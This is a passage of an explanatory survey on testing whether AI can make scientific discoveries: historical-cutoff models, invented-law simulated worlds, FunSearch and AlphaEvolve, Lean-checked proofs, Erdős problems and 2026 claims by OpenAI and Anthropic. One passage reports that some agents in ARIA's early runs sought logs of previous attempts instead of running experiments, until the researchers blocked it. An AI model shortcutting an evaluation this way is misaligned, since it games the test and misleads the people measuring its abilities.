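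The table compares the three models with Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. Luo and colleagues measured the values in the last two columns. The science questions are multiple-choice, written for schoolchildren, and guessing would score about 25%. The last column gives the share of events before the cutoff that each model's chat version could both explain and date.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | School science | Past events recalled |
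|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 | 37% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 43% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 56% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | modern text | 2025 | 77% | not tested |

Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of the questions. Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in old-fashioned prose. In this test, a model picks the most likely ending to a description of an everyday activity. With the older wording, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which still left the modern model well ahead.

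The larger problem is the shortage of text. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model of about the same size, was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as TypewriterLM. Developers can scan more old books, but only a limited number exist.

### Finding text that leaked in

A rediscovery test needs much cleaner training data than most tests do, because a single encyclopedia article on relativity could reveal the answer. Scans of old books contain a lot of modern material, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and notes by later editors. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove it.

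Leaks can also enter when developers train a model that only continues text to answer questions, because they usually use modern models to help. Talkie's developers had one Claude model judge its answers and another hold conversations with it. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, quotes their admission that this "inevitably shapes" its behaviour. A smaller version of Talkie emerged from this training "speaking in listicles". Luo and colleagues limited their training answers to words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

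To check for leaks afterwards, they measured how much descriptions of 2,344 historical events surprised each model:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) / length in bytes

An ordinary English letter takes one byte. If a model gives a 60-letter description a probability of 2^−120, its surprise is 120/60, or 2 bits per byte, and at 2^−180 it would be 3. If a model has a clean training cutoff, its surprise should rise for events after that date. Surprise rose for the historical models but stayed nearly flat for a modern Llama model.

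This check can miss individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain and date events from before and after their cutoffs. TypewriterLM's better chat version gave a fully correct answer for 0.1% of later events and showed some knowledge of 0.6%. But it showed some knowledge of only 20% of the events before its cutoff, so its low scores on later events don't rule out leaks. If it recalls leaked events at about that 20% rate, roughly 3% of the later events are in its training text. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event may appear only once and be harder to recall, or lower, since some answers may be lucky guesses.

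Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in how they dated the books. Library catalogues often list a journal under the year it began, so a 1965 volume of a journal founded in 1890 would pass the filter. Later knowledge also leaked into Talkie, which correctly named the US president in 1936. Leaked attitudes are harder to detect than leaked facts, because no simple question can show whether a model has picked up a later way of thinking. In a test about relativity, one such leak could be the modern habit of treating space and time together.

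### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can also hide the answer from an AI by making it up. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, built five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that would be wrong on Earth. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes how a group of agents called Albert tries to find the rules. One agent proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment with the world's three to six instruments. They repeat this for up to 24 hours and then submit a theory.

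GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and four of the five in the cause-and-effect world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found all five in the cause-and-effect world but only two in the chemistry world. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the 25 rules overall. The best scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

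The scoring is generous because Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world, counted only its best run, and took nothing off for false rules. They kept the rules secret to stop future models from learning them, so outsiders can't judge how strange the worlds are. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026, web version) raises the worry that worlds written with help from models may suit the way models think.

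In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. Rowstron and Chadha blocked this because it spoiled the comparison between models. Human scientists would also have looked for earlier results, since knowledge accumulates when investigators read what others have found. The test is designed to measure one investigator working alone, so it has to forbid much of what makes intellectual progress possible.

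In a companion test, agents looked for the best mixture of 40 compounds and lost points if they ran too many experiments. Letting them write their own code or keep notes on strategy did not reliably raise their scores. When agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

ARIA's test and *DiscoverPhysics* support the mechanism premise more clearly than any historical model has so far, because language models found laws that they could not have read about. But people designed every world in these tests to have a few rules that an agent can find with the instruments provided, whereas Einstein did not know whether his problem had a solution.

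For AInstein, a 2025 test, Shambhavi Mishra and colleagues reduced about 1,200 machine-learning papers to short statements of the problem each one solved, then asked language models to propose solutions without looking anything up. The models sometimes found workable solutions, including the published ones, but their success depended heavily on the wording of the problem. The test is weaker evidence about discovery than it seems, because somebody who knew the solution had already stated the problem clearly, and the models may have read some of the papers during training.

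### What happens when the names disappear

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026), a paper about how automated systems decide which discoveries to accept, tested whether a model was judging theories or remembering them. The researchers showed a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model two candidate theories and asked which was the reinterpretation, meaning a theory that makes the same predictions as an old one but assumes less. For example, Einstein's special relativity kept the equations of the physicist Hendrik Lorentz but dropped the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light.

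The researchers used three pairs of theories from history and two invented pairs, with 12 trials for each. One version kept the real names, a second replaced every name with a meaningless one, and a third also removed the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Pair of theories | Names shown | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
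| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these five pairs the model behaved as though it was recalling, not judging. It still got the relativity pair right after the names were replaced, and they think this is because the formula, 1/√(1 − *v*²), is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. On the other four pairs, the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials (35%) with the names replaced.

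However, the two made-up pairs don't fit this explanation very well. The model had no history to recall for them, yet its score still fell from 83% to 25%. Names also help a reader understand a theory, and a physicist would find a page of equations much harder to follow if somebody replaced "mass" and "charge" with nonsense words. The researchers note that changing names can lower models' scores even on primary-school arithmetic. So the experiment shows that one fairly small model relied heavily on names, but not that it relied on memory. It also tested only the choice between two theories, which is easier than thinking of one.

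### Zahavy's argument from scarce data

If modern models already know the answers and historical models are still weak, a theoretical argument might show whether language models could pass these tests at all. Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that they couldn't. The argument builds on the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds.

- **Deduction** starts from a rule and a case and arrives at a result. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
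- **Induction** starts from cases and results and arrives at a rule. These beans are from this bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
- **Abduction** starts from a surprising result and arrives at an explanation. These beans are white, and all the beans in that bag are white, so perhaps these came from that bag.

Abduction can also propose a new rule, which is what Zahavy thinks general relativity required. He argues that induction could not have produced the theory, because Einstein had almost no data that contradicted Newton's. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury. The long axis of its ellipse turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, an excess that would take about three million years to add up to a full circle. Astronomers had attributed it to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A program that learned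 by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and adding Vulcan would have been a much smaller change than curving space and time. For this reason Zahavy rejects Schmidhuber's theory of discovery as compression progress.

Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because someone has to supply the axioms it starts from. Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at his axioms through mental simulation. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Zahavy thinks Einstein could recognise that the two situations are equivalent because he knew what weight and acceleration feel like. Language models lack such experience, so he calls them "structurally incapable" of the leap. He recommends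 world models, programs that simulate a physical environment and let an agent act in it.

Einstein did have one very good clue in the data. Mass does two jobs in Newton's theory. Inertial mass, *m*ᵢ, determines how hard an object is to accelerate, and gravitational mass, *m*g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. An object therefore falls with acceleration

*a* = (*m*g / *m*ᵢ) × *g*

All objects fall alike only if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for everything. Newton's theory does not require this, but experiments had confirmed it to about one part in a billion. BACON's first rule, which reports any quantity that stays constant, would have detected it. The equality was a surprising fact with no explanation, the kind of fact abduction starts from, even though it gave a learner no error to correct.

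Zahavy also concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. That derivation was most of the hard labour. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but they dropped them because Grossmann mistakenly concluded that they didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two years to find the mistake. Zahavy thinks a current system could find errors like this by trying different subsets of the assumptions. Einstein lectured on his unfinished theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and by November the mathematician David Hilbert had reached closely related equations, which is some evidence that others could have done the remaining work.

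The concession weakens the argument more than Zahavy allows. If software can work out the consequences of any set of assumptions, it can also test whether they reproduce Newton's law, make all objects fall alike and give Mercury the right orbit. All three checks were available in 1915. A program could use them to evaluate many guesses, most of them bad, and keep those that pass, so the leap doesn't have to come from a special faculty. Einstein's own equations passed the Mercury test in November 1915, a week before he published the final version.

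How much computation the search needs depends on how often the model guesses right. Suppose that a model, asked why all objects fall at the same rate, proposes the equivalence principle once in 100,000 attempts. The program would need to test about 100,000 ideas, and each test might take a long derivation. Insight would reduce the computation, but the search could succeed without it. Nobody knows the real frequency, and it could be far lower for a model that has never read about relativity.

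Zahavy's paper therefore gives little support to critics of the mechanism premise. He hopes that world models will turn the leap into "a reproducible algorithmic process", so he thinks software can make it. He disagrees with people who expect language models to make the leap by reading more text, and he reports no experiment that would settle that disagreement.

### Planck and the need for experience

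Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree with Zahavy that language models can't make the leap but disagree about the reason. They describe two earlier replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and a hypothetical particle that carries gravity. The derivation also needs quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915, so it shows that a physicist can reach the theory without imagining a falling body, but not that a model trained only on material up to 1911 could. Farmer suggests that some leaps consist of recognising that two known structures are the same, which a diagram can be enough to reveal.

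Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck. In 1900 Planck was trying to explain how much light a hot object gives off at each frequency. Classical physics implied that the energy would rise without limit at high frequencies, so that any warm object would give off infinite energy. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with light only in separate amounts of size

*E* = *h* × *ν*

where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a constant. At high frequencies each amount is so large that the object can rarely supply one, and the total stays finite. Balani and Panda say that this idea came from a contradiction in the theory, with no bodily experience and no helpful data.

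Balani and Panda are probably right about the bodily experience, but the history doesn't support what they say about the data. In October 1900 the experimenter Heinrich Rubens told Planck about new infrared measurements that disagreed with the accepted formula. Planck quickly found a new formula that fitted them, then spent about two months looking for assumptions from which he could derive it. The infinite energy seems to have played little part, and physicists named the problem the ultraviolet catastrophe only in 1911. Finding the formula was close to what equation finders do. To derive it, Planck worked backwards from a result he trusted to assumptions that would imply it, and the Logic Theorist did something similar with theorems in 1956. His case therefore gives more support to the idea that discovery is a search than their account suggests.

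The Standard Model, the present theory of particles and forces, provides better examples of ideas that came from contradictions in a theory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight new concepts that went into the model and finds that four began with a theoretical requirement rather than a measurement. For instance, physicists proposed that quarks have a property called colour because one known particle otherwise seemed to contain three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum theory forbids. These cases support Zahavy's claim that fitting data is not enough. They are also encouraging for software, because a program can look for contradictions without a laboratory. However, the researchers know of no automated discovery system that includes a formal theory in which it could prove such results.

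Balani and Panda's explanation is that being wrong has no consequences for a language model. Its parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so a mistaken rule stays in place however badly it fails. They cite experiments in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as the problems got harder, while the spread of its answers, a measure of its uncertainty, hardly changed. They conclude that a system needs some physical mechanism that gives errors consequences serious enough to force it to change its assumptions.

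This fairly describes a model that answers a question once. But researchers can put a model inside a program that discards any hypothesis an experiment contradicts, and reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters when an answer fails. Errors have consequences in both cases, and Balani and Panda don't explain why the consequences would have to be more physical than these.

Other tests suggest that models can do abduction, but only to a limited degree. Balani and Panda cite a 2025 test in which Sun and Saparov asked models for the simplest correct explanation of facts about invented worlds. The models did reasonably well in simple worlds and much worse in complicated ones, even after reinforcement learning.

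### How to read a pass or a failure

If a model with a clean cutoff before 1907 arrived at the equivalence principle and then at Einstein's equations, that would be the best evidence yet for the head-start version of the claim. It would also support the mechanism premise at the step where critics most often say insight is necessary. The same result from a model with a 1911 cutoff that had read Einstein's papers would show much less, and Zahavy could accept it without changing his mind.

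The number of tries the model had would also matter. If graders read 10,000 answers and found one that matched Einstein's, they would have done most of the selection, using knowledge of the right answer that physicists in 1915 didn't have. A fair test would require the system to choose its own best answer. Even then, a single pass could come from an undetected leak, so requiring several breakthroughs in different fields would be safer, as the Einstein Test may do.

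Success on such a test would be little evidence about the simplicity premise and none about the from-scratch version, because the model would have learned from billions of words written by people.

If any of the present historical models failed to rediscover later science, that would be little evidence against the mechanism premise. TypewriterLM gets more than half of a set of schoolchildren's science questions wrong, so it can't be expected to find general relativity, and its failure would not show which part of the task was too hard.

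It would still be evidence of how much text present methods need, though. A person who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day over 30 years would get through about 1.6 billion words. TypewriterLM's training text is perhaps 25 times as long, and Einstein surely read far less than 1.6 billion words. He also had eyes, hands and teachers, but the comparison suggests that the main problem is how little present methods learn from each page. If they can't learn more from the same books, there may never be enough old text to train a model that could take Hassabis's test properly.

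Developers could avoid much of this problem by withholding more recent work. A model with a 2024 cutoff was trained on trillions of tokens but on nothing scientists published in 2025, which is why Uzunoglu and colleagues could test their models on newly recorded materials. This makes leaks easier to control, but few recent discoveries changed their field as much as relativity did. Researchers can test weak models on discoveries that important, but so far they have no way to test strong ones on them.

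## New results from language models paired with automatic checkers

The answer to an unsolved problem can't have leaked into a model's training data. Researchers who set a program an open problem therefore don't need a model trained only on old books, but they do need a way to recognise a correct answer. In mathematics and much of computer science, another program can often check the answer. Language models paired with such programs have produced new results since 2023, including, in the autumn of 2026, results on some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

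### The loop behind FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In the card game Set, players look for three cards that form a line in a four-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction. The largest group of cards without a line has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians call such a group a cap set and look for the largest one in higher dimensions. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until 2023, when Google DeepMind's program FunSearch found one with 512.

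FunSearch repeats a short series of steps.

1. A person writes an evaluator and a simple starting program. For cap sets, the program gives each point a priority. A fixed routine then goes through the points from the highest priority down and adds each one that doesn't complete a line.
2. The system picks some of the better programs so far and puts them in a prompt that asks a language model to improve on them.
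3. The model writes a new program.
4. The evaluator runs the program. It discards programs that crash or break the rules, and scores the others by the size of the cap set.
5. A database stores the program with its score. It keeps several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other approaches.
6. The system builds the next prompt from the updated database and goes back to step 3.

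The language model doesn't change during the run, so everything the system learns is in the database. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses the same loop on a larger scale. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), FunSearch changes short pieces of code to raise a single score, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole collections of code in several languages and optimize for several objectives at once.

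AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and then within them takes 7 × 7, or 49. Larger matrices also divide into blocks, so the saving grows with size. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the count falls from 49^6 to 48^6, or from about 13.8 billion to 12.2 billion.

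This was the first improvement on Strassen's method for that case in 56 years, but the record is narrow. Abraham Waksman published a 46-multiplication method in 1970, though it doesn't work on blocks. Other known methods need far fewer multiplications for matrices too large to be useful. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known count in 38 of 54 matrix sizes, beat it in 14, and fell short in two.

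AlphaEvolve can also evolve a program that searches for the answer instead of one that outputs it directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this helps because one compute-heavy call to the language model can produce a search procedure that then runs many times, using little compute each time.

People do a good deal of work around the automated loop of proposing and checking. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies the instructions, the first example and the evaluator. In one set of mathematical experiments, described in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the problem statements were brief and contained no hints, but people then checked the numbers and reconstructed missing arguments. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) warns that the score can creep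 up by chance without real progress. It also says that people often notice what they left out of an experiment's design only once it is running.

### How informed the guesses are

The loop has the same parts as Campbell's recipe for discovery, but Campbell required blind variation, and a language model's guesses aren't blind. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* attributes AlphaEvolve's useful changes to the code and mathematics its models were trained on. AM failed at making useful small changes to long programs, but a language model usually writes code that runs and is relevant to the problem. The model still can't predict which of its attempts will score well, so it needs the evaluator to pick them out.

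AlphaEvolve is good evidence for the mechanism premise on this kind of problem, because every step from the prompt to the stored program follows a rule, and the result was new. It supports only the head-start version of the claim, since its guesses depend on so much human writing. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor provides a little evidence for the from-scratch version. It read no human text and learned to multiply matrices as if it were playing a game. In 2022 it reduced the number of multiplications needed for 4 × 4 matrices to 47, for arithmetic with only 0 and 1. Both systems had an evaluator that could count multiplications instantly.

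AlphaEvolve's database covers one problem at a time, so the system does not achieve cumulative discovery as Wang and colleagues define it. But other groups can reproduce the loop. *The Little Scientist* mentions CodeEvolve, a free alternative whose developers report that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems.

### Why mathematics is the easiest case

Some mathematical answers are easy to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to send each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to another point. Suppose such a rule stretches or shrinks every small region by the same factor, and the factor isn't zero. The conjecture implies that it never sends two different points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable, one of its models. Writing *u* for 1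 + *xy*, the coordinates of the new point are

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

This rule doubles every small volume, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check these three results by hand in a few minutes. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, and several other mathematicians verified the answer.

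Most open problems need a proof, which is much harder to check. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Other sciences have no equivalent to the kernel, which is faster than a human referee, needs no laboratory, works in every branch of mathematics, and is unaffected by how confidently a proof is presented.

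Blind search does badly when a checker only accepts or rejects a proof, because half a proof earns no credit. Mathematicians avoid this problem by dividing a proof into smaller statements, or lemmas, and Lean can check each one separately. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean, and reports that the system proved 258 lemmas and theorems on the way to seven main results.

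Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose somebody translates Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number is the sum of two primes", omitting "above 2". A program could refute that statement with the number 2, and Lean would accept the refutation. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a person still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

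Formal proofs can also be very long, because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, lacks many results that mathematicians cite in a line. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because one deep theorem was missing from the library.

### Problems that Erdős posed

Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, has a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. They became a common test for AI because they are short and people already wanted the answers. But the site's list of open problems depends on what Bloom and his readers know. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, and Bloom replied that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about. *Notes on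 Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives another example, an AI proof of problem 397. That problem had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The AI solution to Erdős Problem 728 held up better. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto gave an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro to Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean system, which produced a formal proof within days. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a reader who had found earlier solutions to other problems supposedly first solved by AI found none for this one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor and says known methods were enough to solve it.

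Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had solved four Erdős problems by itself in December 2025. *LeanMarathon* reports that only 13 of 200 graded answers from the same project (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", so graders had to check about 15 answers for each correct one. A later Google DeepMind system combined language models with Lean, so that software does most of the checking. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), that system solved nine open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years.

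An OpenAI model produced a more important result on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid have 12 such pairs. The model found arrangements that do much better than a carefully chosen grid, which Erdős believed was impossible. OpenAI explains that these arrangements use algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in number systems larger than the integers.

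According to Bloom's analysis, quoted by The Decoder, people had missed the answer because finding it required a mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, think of moving the construction into larger number systems, and know a specialised theory about them. Human mathematicians had developed all the tools decades earlier. The result is strong evidence that software can make unlikely combinations of existing ideas, and it also shows how much can remain undiscovered among them.

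### What a solved problem costs

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, the research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. He chose 68 conjectures that he thought would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. The models worked for up to 72 hours without internet access, but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier (Epoch AI, 2026). To pass, a model had to submit a Lean proof or disproof of exactly the stated conjecture.

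Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It solved two, disproving problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proving problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. Including failed attempts, the run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
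|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, and Astra's proof shows he was wrong.

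The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, which is less than a year's salary for an American postdoctoral researcher. Extra attempts helped less than the table suggests. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on problems that Astra never solved, and Astra succeeded on every attempt at two of the five problems it did solve. Copies of one model seem to make similar guesses, so running more of them is a poor substitute for using a better model.

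Writing the proofs in Lean adds to the cost, so the prices overstate what it costs to find a proof. A model that found a correct proof idea but ran out of money while translating it into Lean would count as a failure. The benchmark also covers only the kinds of mathematics that interested Erdős.

### OpenAI's claims of autumn 2026

Prices and success rates changed within weeks. By 29 October 2026, people or programs had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI credits many of the solutions to 722 manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model wrote and OpenAI published on 6 October. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) repeats OpenAI's statement that it had solved or made substantial progress on 372 open problems, almost always with one agent and one prompt.

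*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372 of them, or about 9%. It claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics.

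They estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was about 11 times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. Even the upper figure is a quarter of what Epoch AI paid per problem a month earlier, although its problems were probably harder. This is the best evidence so far for the cost premise in mathematics. The results also give some support to the simplicity premise, since one model with one kind of prompt worked across most broad areas of mathematics. It is harder to tell how much people helped, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

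Formal statements do not always match the written proofs they accompany. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a valid solution and that the paper contains a different argument.

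OpenAI's solution also relies on a specially designed outside force that pushes the fluid until the equations break down. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a proof for the case without such a force, which mathematicians consider the central question. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that this proof has no official recognition yet. It also reports that Buckmaster had earlier accused OpenAI of possibly using his information without permission, which the company denies.

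On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. The first is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of values for 100 variables takes 2^100, or about 10^30, tries. The best known algorithms take roughly 1.31^*n* steps for *n* variables, which is about 500 billion for 100. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the claim that no algorithm can get this number, now 1.31, below some limit above 1. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that gets below any such limit as *n* grows, so if the proof is right, ETH is false. Hundreds of papers use ETH to argue that other problems have no fast solution.

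OpenAI says the model found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though still strong enough to refute ETH. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, agreed to lead an independent examination with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three say taking part does not mean they certify the proof.

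By 30 October Anthropic had also announced a disproof of ETH, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. The two disproofs resemble the multiple discoveries Merton listed, but they may not be fully independent. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, so word that it was false would have been a useful hint.

The second result concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full fractal dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this for three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved a stronger statement about how waves focus, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991 and which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version and left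 mathematicians to explain it.

The third result concerns half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had never proved that its equations define a consistent theory without approximations. OpenAI says its model has done this in a 1,147-page proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied after comparing the Lean version, which is about a million lines long, with the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

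The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the proof was held up by a lack of labour, which software can supply. He thinks the other half of the problem has no comparable human work to build on, and guesses that a solution is far off. Solving that half would be a better test of how far a model can get beyond what people have already started.

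OpenAI chose the outside reviewers itself and did not pay them. Its panel of mathematical advisers had recommended against giving selected people early access. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the panel's reasons, which include unequal access and the risk that a company uses the reviewers' reputations to gain credibility.

### Anthropic's claims

Atlantico's *L'IA, moteur absolu de la découverte scientifique* (15 November 2026) cited two solved physics problems and a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem as signs of what Anthropic's Claude agents could now do. These achievements differ in kind, and the Fermat proof dates from September.

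Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed its proof in 1995 with the help of Richard Taylor. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, confirms that an internal Anthropic model has translated a whole proof into Lean. Buzzard has £1 million to formalise the theorem over five years, and the model took 11 days. He compiled its 13.4 million lines, and they passed an independent checker. But the code follows a 1995 exposition, so it "adds nothing" to the mathematics. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* says that people gave only occasional high-level guidance. The achievement matters here mainly because software that translates long proofs quickly could let Lean check far more of the results that people and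 models write in ordinary prose.

Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) credits the model Claude Fable 5.2 with two new physics results. One concerns the modular bootstrap, a method that uses consistency conditions alone to work out what certain quantum theories can look like. The other concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which a hot gas in a particular kind of curved space gives way to a black hole. Theorists can describe the same transition with a quantum theory without gravity. They knew that the transition is abrupt, like boiling, when the theory's forces are strong, but not whether it stays abrupt when the forces are weak.

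The answer depends on the sign of one number, *b*, which physicists had been unable to calculate since they posed the question in 2003. *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026) gives Claude's result as

*b* = −0.001481 × λ²

where λ is the strength of the forces. The negative sign means that the transition stays abrupt. A physicist set the task, and one copy of Claude coordinated several others that worked on separate parts. They checked the result with independent programs and against known exact cases. One group of coefficients came from a single method, though the researchers say that an error there would not change the sign. By 10 November the paper had not been through peer review. A calculation like this has no kernel to approve it, so confidence depends on how many different methods agree.

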